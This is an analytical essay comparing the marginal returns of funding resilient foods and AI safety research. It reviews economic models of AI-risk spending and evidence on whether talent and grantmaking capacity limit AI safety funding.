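Both papers include estimates that allow a partial test of whether returns are logarithmic, though neither paper carries it out. They estimate the benefit of the full program and of ALLFED's work so far, which cost less than $1 million for food and less than $100,000 for industry. If returns are logarithmic from that point on, the benefit of spending the same sum again can be calculated from the total for the program. The figures in the table are shares of the long-term harm from the worst catastrophe considered, a nuclear war or a worldwide loss of industry.

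| Version | Averted by the work so far | Averted by the same sum again, logarithmic returns | Averted by the same sum again, constant returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, survey | 4% | 4.5% | 0.3% |
| Food, expert | 0.4% | 3.8% | 0.5% |
| Industry, poll | 0.1% | 4.9% | 0.13% |
| Industry, expert | 0.004% | 0.33% | 0.006% |

Only the survey answers on food look logarithmic. In the other three versions, the work so far has achieved about as much per dollar as the rest of the program is expected to average. For a logarithmic curve to hold, spending the same sum again would have to achieve roughly 9, 50 or 80 times as much as it did the first time. The people who supplied these numbers do not seem to have had such a curve in mind, and it was applied afterwards in the model.

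The estimates could still fit logarithmic returns from here on. Early research may do little good until someone delivers it to the people who will need it, and delivery costs little. Denkenberger and colleagues give the example of collecting instructions for making farm tools without industry and giving them to some governments and to owners of protected radios. For food, they would prepare to reach national leaders through the media in a catastrophe. If such steps are as valuable as they believe, returns rise at first and fall later. But then the case for the next dollar depends on what those steps would achieve, which a funder could assess directly without assuming a curve.

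The estimated return on the next dollar also depends on the choice of $1 million as the starting point. Denkenberger and colleagues leave out the tens of millions of dollars that companies have probably spent on mushrooms and gas-eating bacteria for commercial reasons, although the food program would otherwise have had to pay for some of that work. They argue that it should be left out because the cheapest first steps, such as alerting leaders, haven't been taken.

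### Eight replies

Eight of the 32 researchers surveyed for the food model replied. Four of the eight had ties to ALLFED, and two co-wrote the paper. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that these respondents might overrate both the harm from nuclear war and the value of resilient foods. They add that the survey questions presupposed that war would reduce humanity's potential and that preparation would help. They expect these biases to favour resilient foods.

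Estimates of the share of nuclear-war harm that $100 million would avert also ranged from 3% to 90%. With only eight replies, one or two high estimates can raise the mean a lot, and the simulation draws directly from those eight numbers.

The expert version relies on the judgement of one person, Sandberg, who is also an author, so it is limited as an independent check. According to the authors' reply to their evaluators, he chose his inputs without seeing the survey version's. His figures are more cautious than the survey's on most points, which makes the two versions' agreement on the result more informative. But much of that agreement comes from the AI estimate and the logarithm, which both versions share.

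### The evaluators' objections

In 2023 the Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research, chose the food paper as its first case. *Unjournal's 1st eval is up* (david_reinstein, 2023) lists the evaluators as Alex Bates, a cost-effectiveness analyst, Anca Hanea, who studies expert judgement, and Scott Janzwood, a political scientist. Their overall ratings were 40, 80 and 65 out of 100. Janzwood, a friend and former colleague of Sandberg, did not consider himself qualified to judge the methods.

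Bates found it very surprising that the authors never tried another curve, since he thinks the paper's whole premise depends on the logarithmic one. The authors did test how many inputs would have to be wrong to reverse their result for the next dollar. Three had to be at their pessimistic ends at once in the survey version, and five in the expert version. That test varied only the food inputs, not the AI estimate or the curve. Bates added that it assumes the authors know where the pessimistic ends are. If the true value of a single input lies well beyond its stated range, fewer errors are enough to reverse the result.

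He also doubted that a marginal return made sense for this program. As he understood it, inventing a resilient food takes about $86 million and spending less achieves nothing, so the marginal return would be zero until the final dollar, which would bring all the benefit. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2023) replied that the program consists of separate research, planning and pilot projects, and that early research costs little and raises the chance of success. As they describe it, the program is closer to the field of many problems for which Cotton-Barratt derived logarithmic returns. Their reply answers the objection that the program is a single step, but it does not show that the projects vary in cost and value as the derivation requires.

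Bates's objection to the total cost is at least as serious. He called it "prima facie absurd" that $86 million could remove about 40% of the impact of a full-scale nuclear war, and noted that the budget seems to include nothing for distributing the food or the knowledge. The authors agreed that $86 million was probably too low and said they had since raised their estimate. Their budget covers only work done before a disaster.

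A higher cost would reduce the value of the average and last dollars much more than that of the next dollar. Suppose the full benefit required $1 billion instead of $100 million. On the survey version's figures, the average food dollar would be worth 2 AI dollars instead of 20, and the last one about 0.4 instead of 6. The next dollar would fall only from 400 to about 270, because the total cost enters that calculation through a logarithm. Provided that the curve is right, a tenfold error in cost would therefore have little effect on the result for the next dollar, which is the one Denkenberger and colleagues are most confident about.

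Bates also worried that the paper compares food only with AI safety and never with doing nothing, so a weak case for AI safety could make a mediocre food program look excellent. The authors replied with an outside benchmark of $200 trillion per world saved for Open Philanthropy's last dollar. Their own AI model gives about $100 billion to $50 trillion, which makes AI safety more cost-effective than that benchmark. This largely answers the worry that they compared food with too weak an alternative by the standards of the time.

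Bates reasoned that companies might develop resilient foods without charity if poor people could afford the foods when harvests fall by 10%, because the companies could expect to profit in such a crisis. More than half of the benefit in the survey version comes from shortfalls of this size. Removing all of that benefit would cut the survey ratios by a little over half, and the last dollar spent on resilient foods would then do about 2 or 3 times as much good as the AI dollar. The expert version would barely change.

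Hanea questioned why the model has two separate halves, which treat nuclear war and AI as if neither affected the other. The authors agreed that the risks interact in many ways. For instance, a war might destroy the factories that make advanced chips, and AI systems in nuclear command might change the chance of a war. They had left out such links because modelling them properly would have taken a long section of its own.

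Bates concluded that this one paper was not enough to justify moving money from AI safety to resilient foods. The authors replied that they had never meant to do that. They chose AI safety as the comparison because many people consider AI the greatest existential risk, and they wanted to show that resilient foods deserve investment too. A donor with a fixed budget still has to choose between the two, but the authors' stated aim is much more modest than the ratio of 400 suggests.

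### AI inputs from 2022

The AI inputs date from 2022 or earlier. The figure of $10 million a year for AI safety comes from a 2017 source, and Coefficient Giving alone now gives about forty times as much. The eventual field may therefore be much larger than 500 researchers. On a logarithmic curve with the same 3% per doubling, each researcher added to a field of 5,000 would be a tenth as useful, and all the ratios in favour of food would rise tenfold.

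Other revisions would favour AI safety. In the model, the expected loss from AI is a little over 5% of humanity's potential, less than half of what the survey version's inputs imply for food catastrophes over just twenty years. Raising the loss from AI to 25%, and the share of it averted by a doubling of the work from 3% to 10%, would increase the AI return about fifteenfold. If the field were also 5,000, AI safety would be about one and a half times as productive as in the paper. The last food dollar would still be more productive than AI safety spending in both versions, by a factor of about 4 in the survey version and 2.5 in the expert version. With the field still at 500, the last food dollar would be less productive in both, but the next food dollar would remain ahead by a factor of about 26 in the survey version and 6 in the expert version. Most of that lead comes from the factor of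 21 or 11 that the logarithm supplies.

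## The case that alignment research is far from its diminishing range

A field's larger size is a disadvantage only if its past spending has used up good opportunities. Economists who study long-run growth tend to doubt that this has happened for AI risk. They estimate what a society would pay to avoid a catastrophe, get an answer measured in percent of national income, and conclude that returns at present spending have barely begun to diminish. If they are right, being larger than resilience puts alignment research at almost no disadvantage.

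### Exponential decay toward a floor

The most explicit version comes from the Stanford economist Charles Jones. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, treats AI as a one-time risk of human extinction that arrives after a fixed number of years. Spending before that date lowers the risk:

risk = (1 − φ)·δ₀ + φ·δ₀·e^(−αNx)

Here N is the number of people, x is the share of income each person spends every year, and α sets how effective the spending is. The other inputs are as follows.

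| Input | Meaning | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ₀ | risk of extinction with no spending | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| φ | share of that risk that unlimited spending could remove | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| ξ | share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 |
| T | years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| Value of life | worth of an average American's remaining life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |

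At the baseline, half of the 1% risk is out of reach, so the curve falls toward a floor of 0.5%. Jones doesn't choose α directly. He chooses ξ, and αN follows from it:

αN = −T·ln(1 − ξ) = 10 × 0.693 = 6.93

Jones writes in slides from August 2025 that spending a year's GDP would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Spending a second year's GDP would remove half of the remaining removable risk, bringing the total to 0.625%.

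A curve of this shape arises when each dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining removable risk. Suppose an AI system has many hidden flaws, all equally hard to find, and researchers search at random. Early on, nearly every discovery is new. Once they have found half the flaws, half of their discoveries are repeats, so the marginal return has halved.

### How slowly the marginal return falls

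The slope of the curve gives the marginal return:

marginal return = αN·φ·δ₀·e^(−αNx)

Only the last factor changes with spending. At 1% of GDP a year, it equals e^(−0.0693), or 0.933, so the marginal return is only about 7% lower than on the first dollar. US GDP is about $31 trillion, so 1% of it is about $310 billion. Coefficient Giving alone gave $400 million to the wider field of AI safety in 2025, which is about a thousandth of a percent of GDP.

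The table compares Jones's baseline with logarithmic returns. It assumes each level of spending continues for ten years and excludes earlier work. The last column gives the steepness η at that point on Jones's curve, which equals αNx.

| Annual spending | Fall in marginal return from its level at $400 million, logarithmic | The same fall on Jones's curve | Steepness of Jones's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
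| $400 million | none | none | 0.0001 |
| $4 billion | 90% | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| $40 billion | 99% | 0.9% | 0.01 |
| $310 billion (1% of GDP) | 99.9% | 7% | 0.07 |
| $4.9 trillion (15.8% of GDP) | 99.99% | 67% | 1.1 |

On Jones's curve, returns diminish as quickly as on a logarithmic curve only when spending reaches about 14% of GDP a year. Below 1% of GDP, the curve is almost a straight line, so a funder could ignore the field's present size.

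Jones's curve fits a risk made up of equally hard problems, while Cotton-Barratt's argument requires problems whose costs vary widely. Even if each of those problems had its own exponential curve, the sum of the curves would be roughly logarithmic between the cheapest and most expensive problems. Jones's model therefore excludes a few cheap, excellent early projects that the field may already have completed. Nothing in the model justifies assuming equal difficulty rather than a range of difficulties.

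A flat curve also doesn't imply a high return. Denkenberger and colleagues assumed that another $3 billion of AI safety work would avert 3% of the bad outcomes. On Jones's baseline, $3 billion averts about 0.003% of the risk, roughly 900 times less. The marginal return barely falls because Jones assumes that making a noticeable difference takes trillions of dollars.

If money were as effective as Denkenberger and colleagues suppose, but the curve kept Jones's shape, the marginal return would halve with every $34 billion spent instead of every $31 trillion. Spending $400 million a year for ten years would lower it by about 8%, so a field of that size would still be near the start of the curve. Spending $40 billion a year for ten years would use up nearly all of the removable risk. With Jones's shape, spending at today's level has little effect on the marginal return over a very wide range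 of assumed effectiveness, but this isn't true of spending a hundred times as large.

### How much the model says to spend

Jones weighs the fall in risk against the consumption people give up. At the baseline, he finds that the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year, which would leave a risk of 0.67%. Halving the initial risk lowers the best amount to 8.3%. The best amount is 7.2% if spending a year's GDP would remove only 20% of the removable risk, and 12.5% if it would remove 80%. The second figure is also below the baseline because the work needs less money. These figures give no weight to future generations. Counting one future generation the size of the present population raises the baseline amount to 29.5%.

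Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in the first table. The average answer was 8.1% of GDP, and 65% of the runs called for at least 1%. A third called for nothing. On a curve that only flattens, the first dollar is the best one, so if it isn't worth its cost, no later dollar is either. Jones gives an approximate test for this. Spending should be zero if

ξ × T × (value of the lives that spending could save, in years of income per person) < 1

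At the baseline, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. It falls to 0.6 if spending is five times less effective or the removable share of the risk is five times smaller, and to 0.3 if the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%.

These recommendations look too high for the model's own inputs. If spending a year's GDP lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, it saves an expected 850,000 of 340 million Americans, at about $36 million per life. The full program, which spends 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, costs about $43 million per life. But the model uses a value of $10 million per life and includes only the people who pay for the program. The likely cause is that the calculation compares the benefit of ten years of spending with the cost of one year.

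Charging for all ten years cuts the value of the first dollar at the baseline from about $4.20 to 42 cents, so the best amount to spend becomes zero. A tenfold higher risk would exactly offset the correction, so a 5% risk would justify the 8.3% of GDP that Jones reports for a risk of 0.5%. Many people would accept 5%, which is the median answer to one version of the question in a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites. But the corrected model no longer supports heavy spending on a risk of 1%, which was a large part of its appeal. The correction does not change the shape of the curve, so the marginal return still falls by 7%.

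The model also covers every way of reducing AI risk. Jones lists slowing development, doing safety research, and focusing on narrow AI for uses such as medicine as possible strategies, but does not say how to divide money among them. So alignment research could run into diminishing returns at a few billion dollars a year even if mitigation as a whole stayed productive at hundreds of billions.

### A price for safety without a curve

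In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much a planner acting for all of humanity would pay to eliminate the risk from AI. They suppose that AI takes over the economy and raises growth to 30% a year, but might also destroy humanity. With a 3% discount rate and what they consider realistic risk aversion, the planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28% in exchange for that growth.

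If nobody can stop the development of AI, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to make AI safe and so remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. To remove a 1% chance of immediate extinction and another 1% chance fifty years later, the planner would give up about a quarter. Growiec and Prettner obtain these numbers with lower risk aversion than they think realistic, so the numbers are conservative in that respect. They are less startling given that the economy is assumed to grow at 30% a year. Growth that fast makes up for an eightfold cut in consumption in about seven years, so the planner is in effect accepting a seven-year delay.

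Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety and alignment research. Their calculation does not establish this by itself, because it does not model how much additional spending would reduce risk. Their figures imply that reducing risk is worth more, but that would not justify funding research that has little chance of reducing it.

### Safety research paid for in computing power

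Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, does specify how research effort turns into safety. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models an AI company that divides its computing power among research that makes models more capable, safety research and paying customers. The starting shares are 50%, 5% and 45%. Safety knowledge grows each month in proportion to

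y(s) = ψ + (1 − ψ)·(s/s₀)^α

where s is the share of computing power that goes to safety research and s₀ is the starting 5%. (This α is an exponent and has nothing to do with Jones's.) Gan sets both ψ and α to one half. Half of the learning at the starting share then needs no dedicated computing power, because the company learns it from models already in use, for example. The other half has square-root returns, so its steepness η is 0.5.

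Doubling the share of computing power used for safety from 5% to 10% raises the rate of learning to 0.5 + 0.5·√2, or 1.21 times its starting level. Nearly tripling the share to 14.8% raises the rate to 1.36 times that level. In Gan's scenario, holding the share at 14.8% for the 18 months in which AI overtakes human experts lowers the chance of losing control from 75% to 58%. Using more of the safety computing power early lowers it to 51%, because knowledge gained early reduces all the danger that follows.

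On this curve, returns are already diminishing at the present scale. Jones compares spending with the whole economy, of which it is a minute share, while Gan compares it with a single company's resources, of which safety research already takes a noticeable share. Gan also makes learning depend on safety's share of computing power rather than the amount. If the company's total doubles and safety keeps its 5%, safety research has twice the computing power but learning is no faster. This is a severe form of diminishing returns, and it matters for a company whose computing power doubles every six months.

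Gan's main question is whether extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from capability research. The answer depends on what share of the company's computing power could serve customers after the 18 months. The extra power should come from customers if that share is above a threshold, and from capability research otherwise. The threshold depends partly on the learning function.

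| Learning function | Extra learning from doubling safety computing power | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (ψ = 0.5, α = 0.5) | 21% | 63.5% |
| ψ = 0.75 | 10% | 75.2% |
| ψ = 0.9 | 4% | 116% |
| α = 0.2 | 7% | 95% |

The less an increase in computing power adds to learning, the stronger the case for slowing capability research, because a slowdown gives all safety learning more time. A threshold above 100% means that capability research should give up computing power no matter how much customers could use. The result also depends on how much delay a cut in capability research causes and how quickly customers' gains from more computing power diminish.

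Gan assumed these exponents rather than estimating them. Based on a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Gan set the overall productivity of safety research so that a twelve-month pause at the start would lower the 75% risk to 40%. The model shows what follows from square-root returns, but it is not evidence that alignment research has them.

### When returns might rise

Returns could also increase with scale, at least for a while. The rule of equalizing marginal returns, which the forum post *Concave and convex altruism* also recommends, relies on diminishing returns. If each dollar makes the next more productive, a funder does better by concentrating on one field and staying with it.

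Fixed costs are one reason to expect that alignment research is far from diminishing returns. Suppose a research group has to spend $5 million on computers and test models before its first experiment, and each experiment then costs $100,000. Including the initial spending, ten experiments cost an average of $600,000 each, and a hundred cost $150,000 each. The average return rises with scale, but the marginal return is zero up to $5 million and constant after that. Fixed costs are therefore a reason to expect constant returns from groups that already have their equipment, and rising returns only from groups still being set up.

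The return on building a shared tool grows with the size of the field. If a program for inspecting the inside of a model saves each researcher 5% of their time, it is worth one extra researcher in a field of 20 and 50 in a field of 1,000. The effect weakens once the most useful tools exist, because the field needs to build each of them only once.

The most important case for alignment research is one where the work has value only if it fully solves the problem, as in the earlier example where safety requires solving three problems. Suppose the chance of solving each is proportional to its funding. If each chance is 10%, the chance of solving all three is 0.1%. Doubling the funding raises each chance to 20% and the joint chance to 0.8%, eight times as much. The marginal return then grows with the square of field size, so η is −2. Returns can't keep growing at this rate, since no chance can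 exceed 100%, and partial solutions probably have some value.

Money also has to go to whichever input is missing. The forum post *Existential risk* points out that if reducing a risk requires some minimum of political capital, adding labour will have little effect. A field might double its research staff and be no closer to success because no government will require developers to use the results.

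Rising returns are a mixed argument for giving to alignment research now. The next dollar does less than later dollars will, so a small donation to a field far from success achieves little unless others will provide much more funding. Expected future funding therefore raises the value of a donation when returns are rising, whereas it lowers that value when returns are diminishing.

Timing might also offset diminishing returns. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) accepts that researchers may pick the easy problems first, but argues that their work becomes more relevant as advanced AI approaches and they can experiment on systems more like the dangerous ones. He guesses that these two effects and growth in the number of researchers together produce roughly linear progress. He estimates, with great uncertainty, that existential risk from AI starts at 50% and falls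 by one percentage point a year.

Linear progress over time can still mean diminishing returns to money. If cumulative effort grows exponentially, McAleese's straight line implies that progress grows with the logarithm of effort, as in Rescher's law.

### Objections and replies

Nobody has measured any of these curves. In a rough version of the argument in his paper, Jones supposes that raising spending by 1% would lower the risk by at least 0.01% of its level. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who discussed the paper at a conference, puts two question marks over that number in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*. He also asks whether surveys of AI researchers give unbiased estimates of the risk, and whether anyone can separate spending on safety from decisions about how fast to develop AI, since most proposed safety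 measures affect both.

Jones replies that an exact answer isn't needed. Gilson (2026), in an interview article for Stanford's business school, quotes him saying that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Lashkari praises the paper and warns against abandoning important problems for lack of data. The simulations cover a wide range of values for the risk and for the effectiveness of spending, but all 10 million runs use an exponential curve, so they don't test the assumption that makes the field's present size irrelevant.

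Another doubt concerns the value placed on a life. In *Existential AI risk*, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) infers this value from US spending on protection against asteroids, another risk that could kill everyone. She estimates that about $3 billion lowered the ten-year risk to Americans by 0.0012 percentage points. Under constant returns, that implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of Jones's benchmark after adjusting for the ten-year wait. At that value, the best level of spending would be zero even in Jones's uncorrected baseline. Chevalier still agrees that society should invest significantly against AI risk. She suggests that voters may struggle to judge very small probabilities and that countries may wait for others to pay, in which case low spending is a poor guide to what people would want if they understood the risk.

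A more practical objection is that there are cheaper ways to save lives. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) summarised Jones's paper for an effective altruism forum. (An OOM is an order of magnitude, or factor of ten.) One commenter replied that charities recommended by GiveWell save a life for about $5,000, some 2,000 times less than the $10 million in Jones's model.

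That comparison is between the most a government would pay to save a life, $10 million, and what it costs charities to save one, $5,000. The cost of saving a life through AI safety depends on how effective the spending is, which nobody has measured. If the initial risk is 1% and the lives of all 8 billion people count, Jones's baseline gives a cost of roughly $1.5 million per life for the first year's worth of GDP spent. If $3 billion instead cuts the risk by 3%, as Denkenberger and colleagues assumed, the cost is about $1,250. The first estimate is 300 times the charities' cost, and the second is a quarter of it.

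Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones is addressing governments, which compare safety measures with a standard value of life rather than with the best charity abroad. Shulman and Thornley defend the same approach in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, arguing that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. This is a fair answer for a government, but a philanthropist who can choose between alignment research, resilience and malaria drugs has no reason to accept $10 million per life as good enough.

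Finally, some spending could do harm. Jones calls $100 billion a year, or a third of one percent of US GDP, "straightforward to justify". A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* feared that spending such a sum would leave the world worse off than spending nothing, because many people who work on AI risk already accuse one another of increasing it. Jones's curve leaves out this possibility, since every dollar on it lowers the risk. The worry applies much less to a million-dollar grant to researchers whose work a funder can inspect than to a sudden hundredfold expansion.

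## The case that people and institutions, not money, set the limit

Neither a logarithmic nor an exponential curve includes the people needed to carry out a large expansion of a field. Absorptive capacity is the amount of money a field can use well in a given period with the people and organisations it has. Many people who work in AI safety think the field's funding is close to that amount. If they are right, the return on the next dollar depends less on how many good research problems remain than on how fast the field can find people to supervise research, start organisations and make grants. Resilience programs face a similar limit on planning and research, but a much weaker one on buying equipment.

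### Three ways to model the limit

The simplest model has constant returns up to a cap:

benefit in a year = c·min(x, K)

Here x is the year's spending and K is the absorptive capacity. Each dollar achieves c until spending reaches K, after which additional dollars achieve nothing. The steepness η is therefore 0 up to the cap and infinite beyond it. The cap applies to a single year, whereas the logarithmic curves above depend on all the money a field has ever received. Money above the cap can be saved until the field has grown.

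Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field has 200 researchers who can each supervise three juniors, and that every person costs $300,000 a year. The field can employ 800 people and spend $240 million a year. If the supervision limit were strict, another dollar would buy nothing this year, but in practice a funder has other options.

One option is to give every supervisor a fourth junior, for $60 million. If thinner supervision cuts each junior's output by a fifth, four juniors do the work of 3.2. The $60 million then adds the work of 40 juniors instead of 200, a fifth of the usual return. Another option is to hire a supervisor from outside the field for an extra $500,000 a year. A team of one supervisor and three juniors then costs $1.7 million instead of $1.2 million, so the return is 29% lower. A third option is to raise all supervisors' pay by $100,000. If that attracts 20 new supervisors,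 the raise for the original 200 costs $20 million and the 20 new teams cost $26 million. Each new team effectively costs $2.3 million, so the return is about half the usual one.

A smoother model treats money and skilled people as partial substitutes. Economists use a production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

output = [a·x^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Output is calculated by raising money (x) and skilled people (L) to the power ρ, taking a weighted average of the two, and raising the result to the power 1/ρ. Here x covers what a funder can buy quickly, such as computing power and junior staff, and L is the supply of experienced people. Both are multiples of their present levels, so output starts at 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily money can replace people. With L fixed, the marginal return on money is a·(output ÷ x)^(1/σ), where a is money's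 weight in the average. In the table, each input has half the weight, and money increases while L stays fixed.

| Elasticity σ | Extra output when money doubles | Fall in marginal return when money doubles | Fall when money grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50% | none | none |
| 2 | 46% | 15% | 34% |
| 1 | 41% | 29% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 56% | 97% |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | none | 100% | 100% |

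An elasticity of 1 gives the square-root returns described earlier. At 0.5, no amount of money can more than double output, and the marginal return falls faster than on a logarithmic curve. But if the supply of skilled people grows as fast as the money, doubling both doubles output and η is 0. A field's returns can therefore diminish quickly over one year but only slightly over ten.

In the third model, growing fast reduces the work existing staff get done, because they have to recruit, train and manage the newcomers. Suppose an organisation of 100 people loses $1 million worth of work when it adds 20 people in a year, and that this loss rises with the square of the number added. Adding 80 people in a year then costs $16 million, or $200,000 per newcomer instead of $50,000. Adding 20 a year for four years costs $4 million at most. On this model, a steady flow of money achieves more than the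 same sum given all at once. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives a similar reason for expanding before new donors arrive. Because organisations need time to hire and plan, Coefficient Giving considers money received today more valuable than money received in two years.

### Supervisors and generalists

The best evidence of a shortage of supervisors comes from MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for new AI safety researchers. In late 2025 it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described many talented juniors and too few senior people to guide them, even at organisations that had the money to hire. A senior researcher can mentor only a few people before quality suffers, so organisations look for candidates who can work almost alone from the start. They also rely heavily on references from researchers they already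 know. Hiring this way probably prolongs the shortage, because juniors who aren't trained now won't be ready to supervise others in five years.

MATS Research describes the result as a synthesis of impressions and gives no figure for how many juniors a supervisor can handle. It also has a stake in the finding, because it trains the people in question. Some large organisations don't fit the general account. They clearly had room for more staff, but internal rules on headcount stopped them from hiring, so neither donations nor more supervisors would have helped.

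AI tools could loosen the limit or tighten it. According to the interviews, experienced engineers notice and correct badly designed AI-written code, while juniors often accept it and someone has to rewrite it later. The organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. A supervisor with good AI tools might then produce as much as a small team does now, which would raise output per supervisor but leave the field just as dependent on supervisors.

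The field is also short of generalists, who manage programs, recruit staff, run organisations and turn research into something a government or company can use. MATS Research found growing demand for them, but programs for generalists expected to train only about 300 people in 2026, compared with between 2,000 and 2,500 for research fellowships. Recruiters say a research vacancy often draws dozens of qualified applicants, whereas a generalist vacancy can draw hundreds of applications but no more than five from people who know the field well enough. These accounts come from people who recruit or train generalists, and nobody has measured how much more research the field would produce if it filled the posts.

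### Founders and grantmakers

Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to start new AI safety organisations, states that "top talent is the bottleneck to progress". Coefficient is sending out talent scouts and paying a bounty for successful referrals. Resolution, a new nonprofit that does alignment research, agrees that a shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams is one of the things that stop funders from spending their money. It admits that its own recruiting may make the shortage worse. Both organisations are recruiting, and neither reports how many good projects went without a founder.

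Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its work in AI safety and biosecurity. In its career guide *Grantmaking for AI safety*, 80,000 Hours reports hearing the same from other major funders. It also quotes Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, who estimated that a new AI grantmaker there would probably direct over $30 million in the first year and might direct over $100 million. Muehlhauser was recruiting at the time, and 80,000 Hours discloses that Coefficient is its main funder.

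Muehlhauser adds that when Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, the money usually stays unspent for another year. The benefit of the hire is therefore that $30 million is spent one year sooner, which is worth less than the $30 million itself. If a year's delay makes the money 10% less useful, the hire is worth about $3 million, still several times any plausible salary. The figure would be higher if dangerous AI systems were only a few years away, and close to zero if Coefficient could use the money equally well later.

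Coefficient Giving's recent growth also shows that the limit can move quickly. Its commitments to AI safety more than doubled in 2025 and are on course to nearly triple in 2026. It attributes part of the acceleration to shorter investigations and fewer approvals, with a typical grant now needing the active consent of only one person besides the investigator. This growth is compatible with fast expansion being difficult, but not with a strict cap on staff time.

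A shortage of grantmakers can also hide a shortage of projects. When Coefficient was still called Open Philanthropy, its technical grantmaker Peter Favaloro agreed that a lack of grantmakers had limited its technical AI safety work. But when he and his colleagues looked for missed opportunities, they found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. A second grantmaker who only read applications would have added little. This helps explain why Coefficient's grantmakers now spend so much time designing projects and persuading people to lead them.

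### Could five organisations take $10 million each?

In the spring of 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander questioned Muehlhauser's claim that money would sit unused. He named five organisations that he said could each use an extra $10 million to do good by Coefficient's own standards: Palisade, Apollo and METR, which study dangerous behaviour and capabilities in AI systems; the MATS fellowship; and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. He offered the list as a quick illustration and had not examined the organisations' budgets.

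Alexander also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, for which he has sometimes evaluated grants. The fund hires people temporarily to spend a month or two reviewing applications and directing millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. He argued that Coefficient could do the same if this works, and that the fund should stop if it goes so badly that the grants cause harm.

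Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good organisation might still have a gap in its budget:

- It wants money from other funders, so that it depends less on Coefficient.
- It could do some good with more money, but less than Coefficient requires of its grants.
- Coefficient funded it recently and can't investigate every new request.
- It is waiting for Coefficient to consider a renewal or expansion.

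He added that in some cases the organisation had already won a large grant and the news had not spread. He also expected most of the new staff time on his team to go into strategy and creating projects, which takes far more time per dollar than answering applications. He believed the Survival and Flourishing Fund did little besides answer applications.

Only the third and fourth reasons on Muehlhauser's list concern staff time. The second is ordinary diminishing returns, since the organisation could use the money but not as well as others could. Muehlhauser did not say how common each reason was, so it's unclear from his reply how much of the problem more grantmakers would solve. The five $10 million grants on Alexander's list total $50 million, about a twentieth of what Coefficient plans to give to AI safety in 2026. His examples make it plausible that the field could use tens of millions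 more at once, but they don't show that it could use another billion.

The exchange is encouraging for a donor outside Coefficient, because an organisation that wants a second funder, or that Coefficient has no time to reconsider, may be a very good place for the donor's next million. The donor still has to find out which of Muehlhauser's reasons applies, but asking the organisation takes little effort.

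### Buying capacity

Recent grants test whether enough money can create capacity. Coefficient Giving describes four from 2026:

| Recipient | Size of grant | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | a new organisation for alignment theory and experiments |
| Redwood Research | over $70 million over two years | expansion of an existing technical research group |
| Epoch AI | $68 million over three years | roughly triple the present capacity for data and analysis on AI |
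| An institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman | $10 million to start | drawing top mathematicians into AI safety |

Coefficient approved the Tsimerman grant twelve days after the first conversation. Resolution, a new organisation, reports in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that its grant took six weeks. Coefficient can evidently grant large sums quickly, at least to people it already trusts.

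Whether Resolution can absorb the money is less certain, and the grant's terms allow for that. Only $108 million of the $160 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff in two years. At the invented field's $300,000 per person, even 80 people would cost only $24 million a year, and the full grant would last almost seven years. But Resolution pays well above what nonprofits and universities do and intends to spend heavily on computing, so it can absorb much more money per experienced researcher than the invented field can.

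Some of that capacity came from elsewhere in the field. Resolution's founding team came from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a smaller alignment nonprofit, and more of their colleagues are joining. Resolution argues that researchers from separate areas will achieve more in one organisation, since a partial success in one area can fill a gap in another. That is plausible, but moving twenty researchers into a better team adds less to the field than finding twenty new ones. Higher salaries likewise add much more capacity when they attract a mathematician who would otherwise have stayed in pure mathematics than when one alignment group outbids another. The Tsimerman institute is therefore a better test of whether money can enlarge the field, though it is too new to judge.

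Epoch AI works in the wider field of AI safety, mostly not on alignment research, but its figures allow a rough check on costs. The $68 million grant is more than double what Coefficient gave it over the previous four years, so average support has risen from below $8.5 million a year to almost $23 million. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026, which matches a third of the new grant. Annual support has therefore grown at least 2.7-fold to pay for a rough tripling of capacity. If Epoch AI were close to a hard limit, each unit of capacity would cost more than before, and these figures do not clearly show that. The comparison is crude because Epoch AI has other funders, and tripling its staff need not triple the value of its work.

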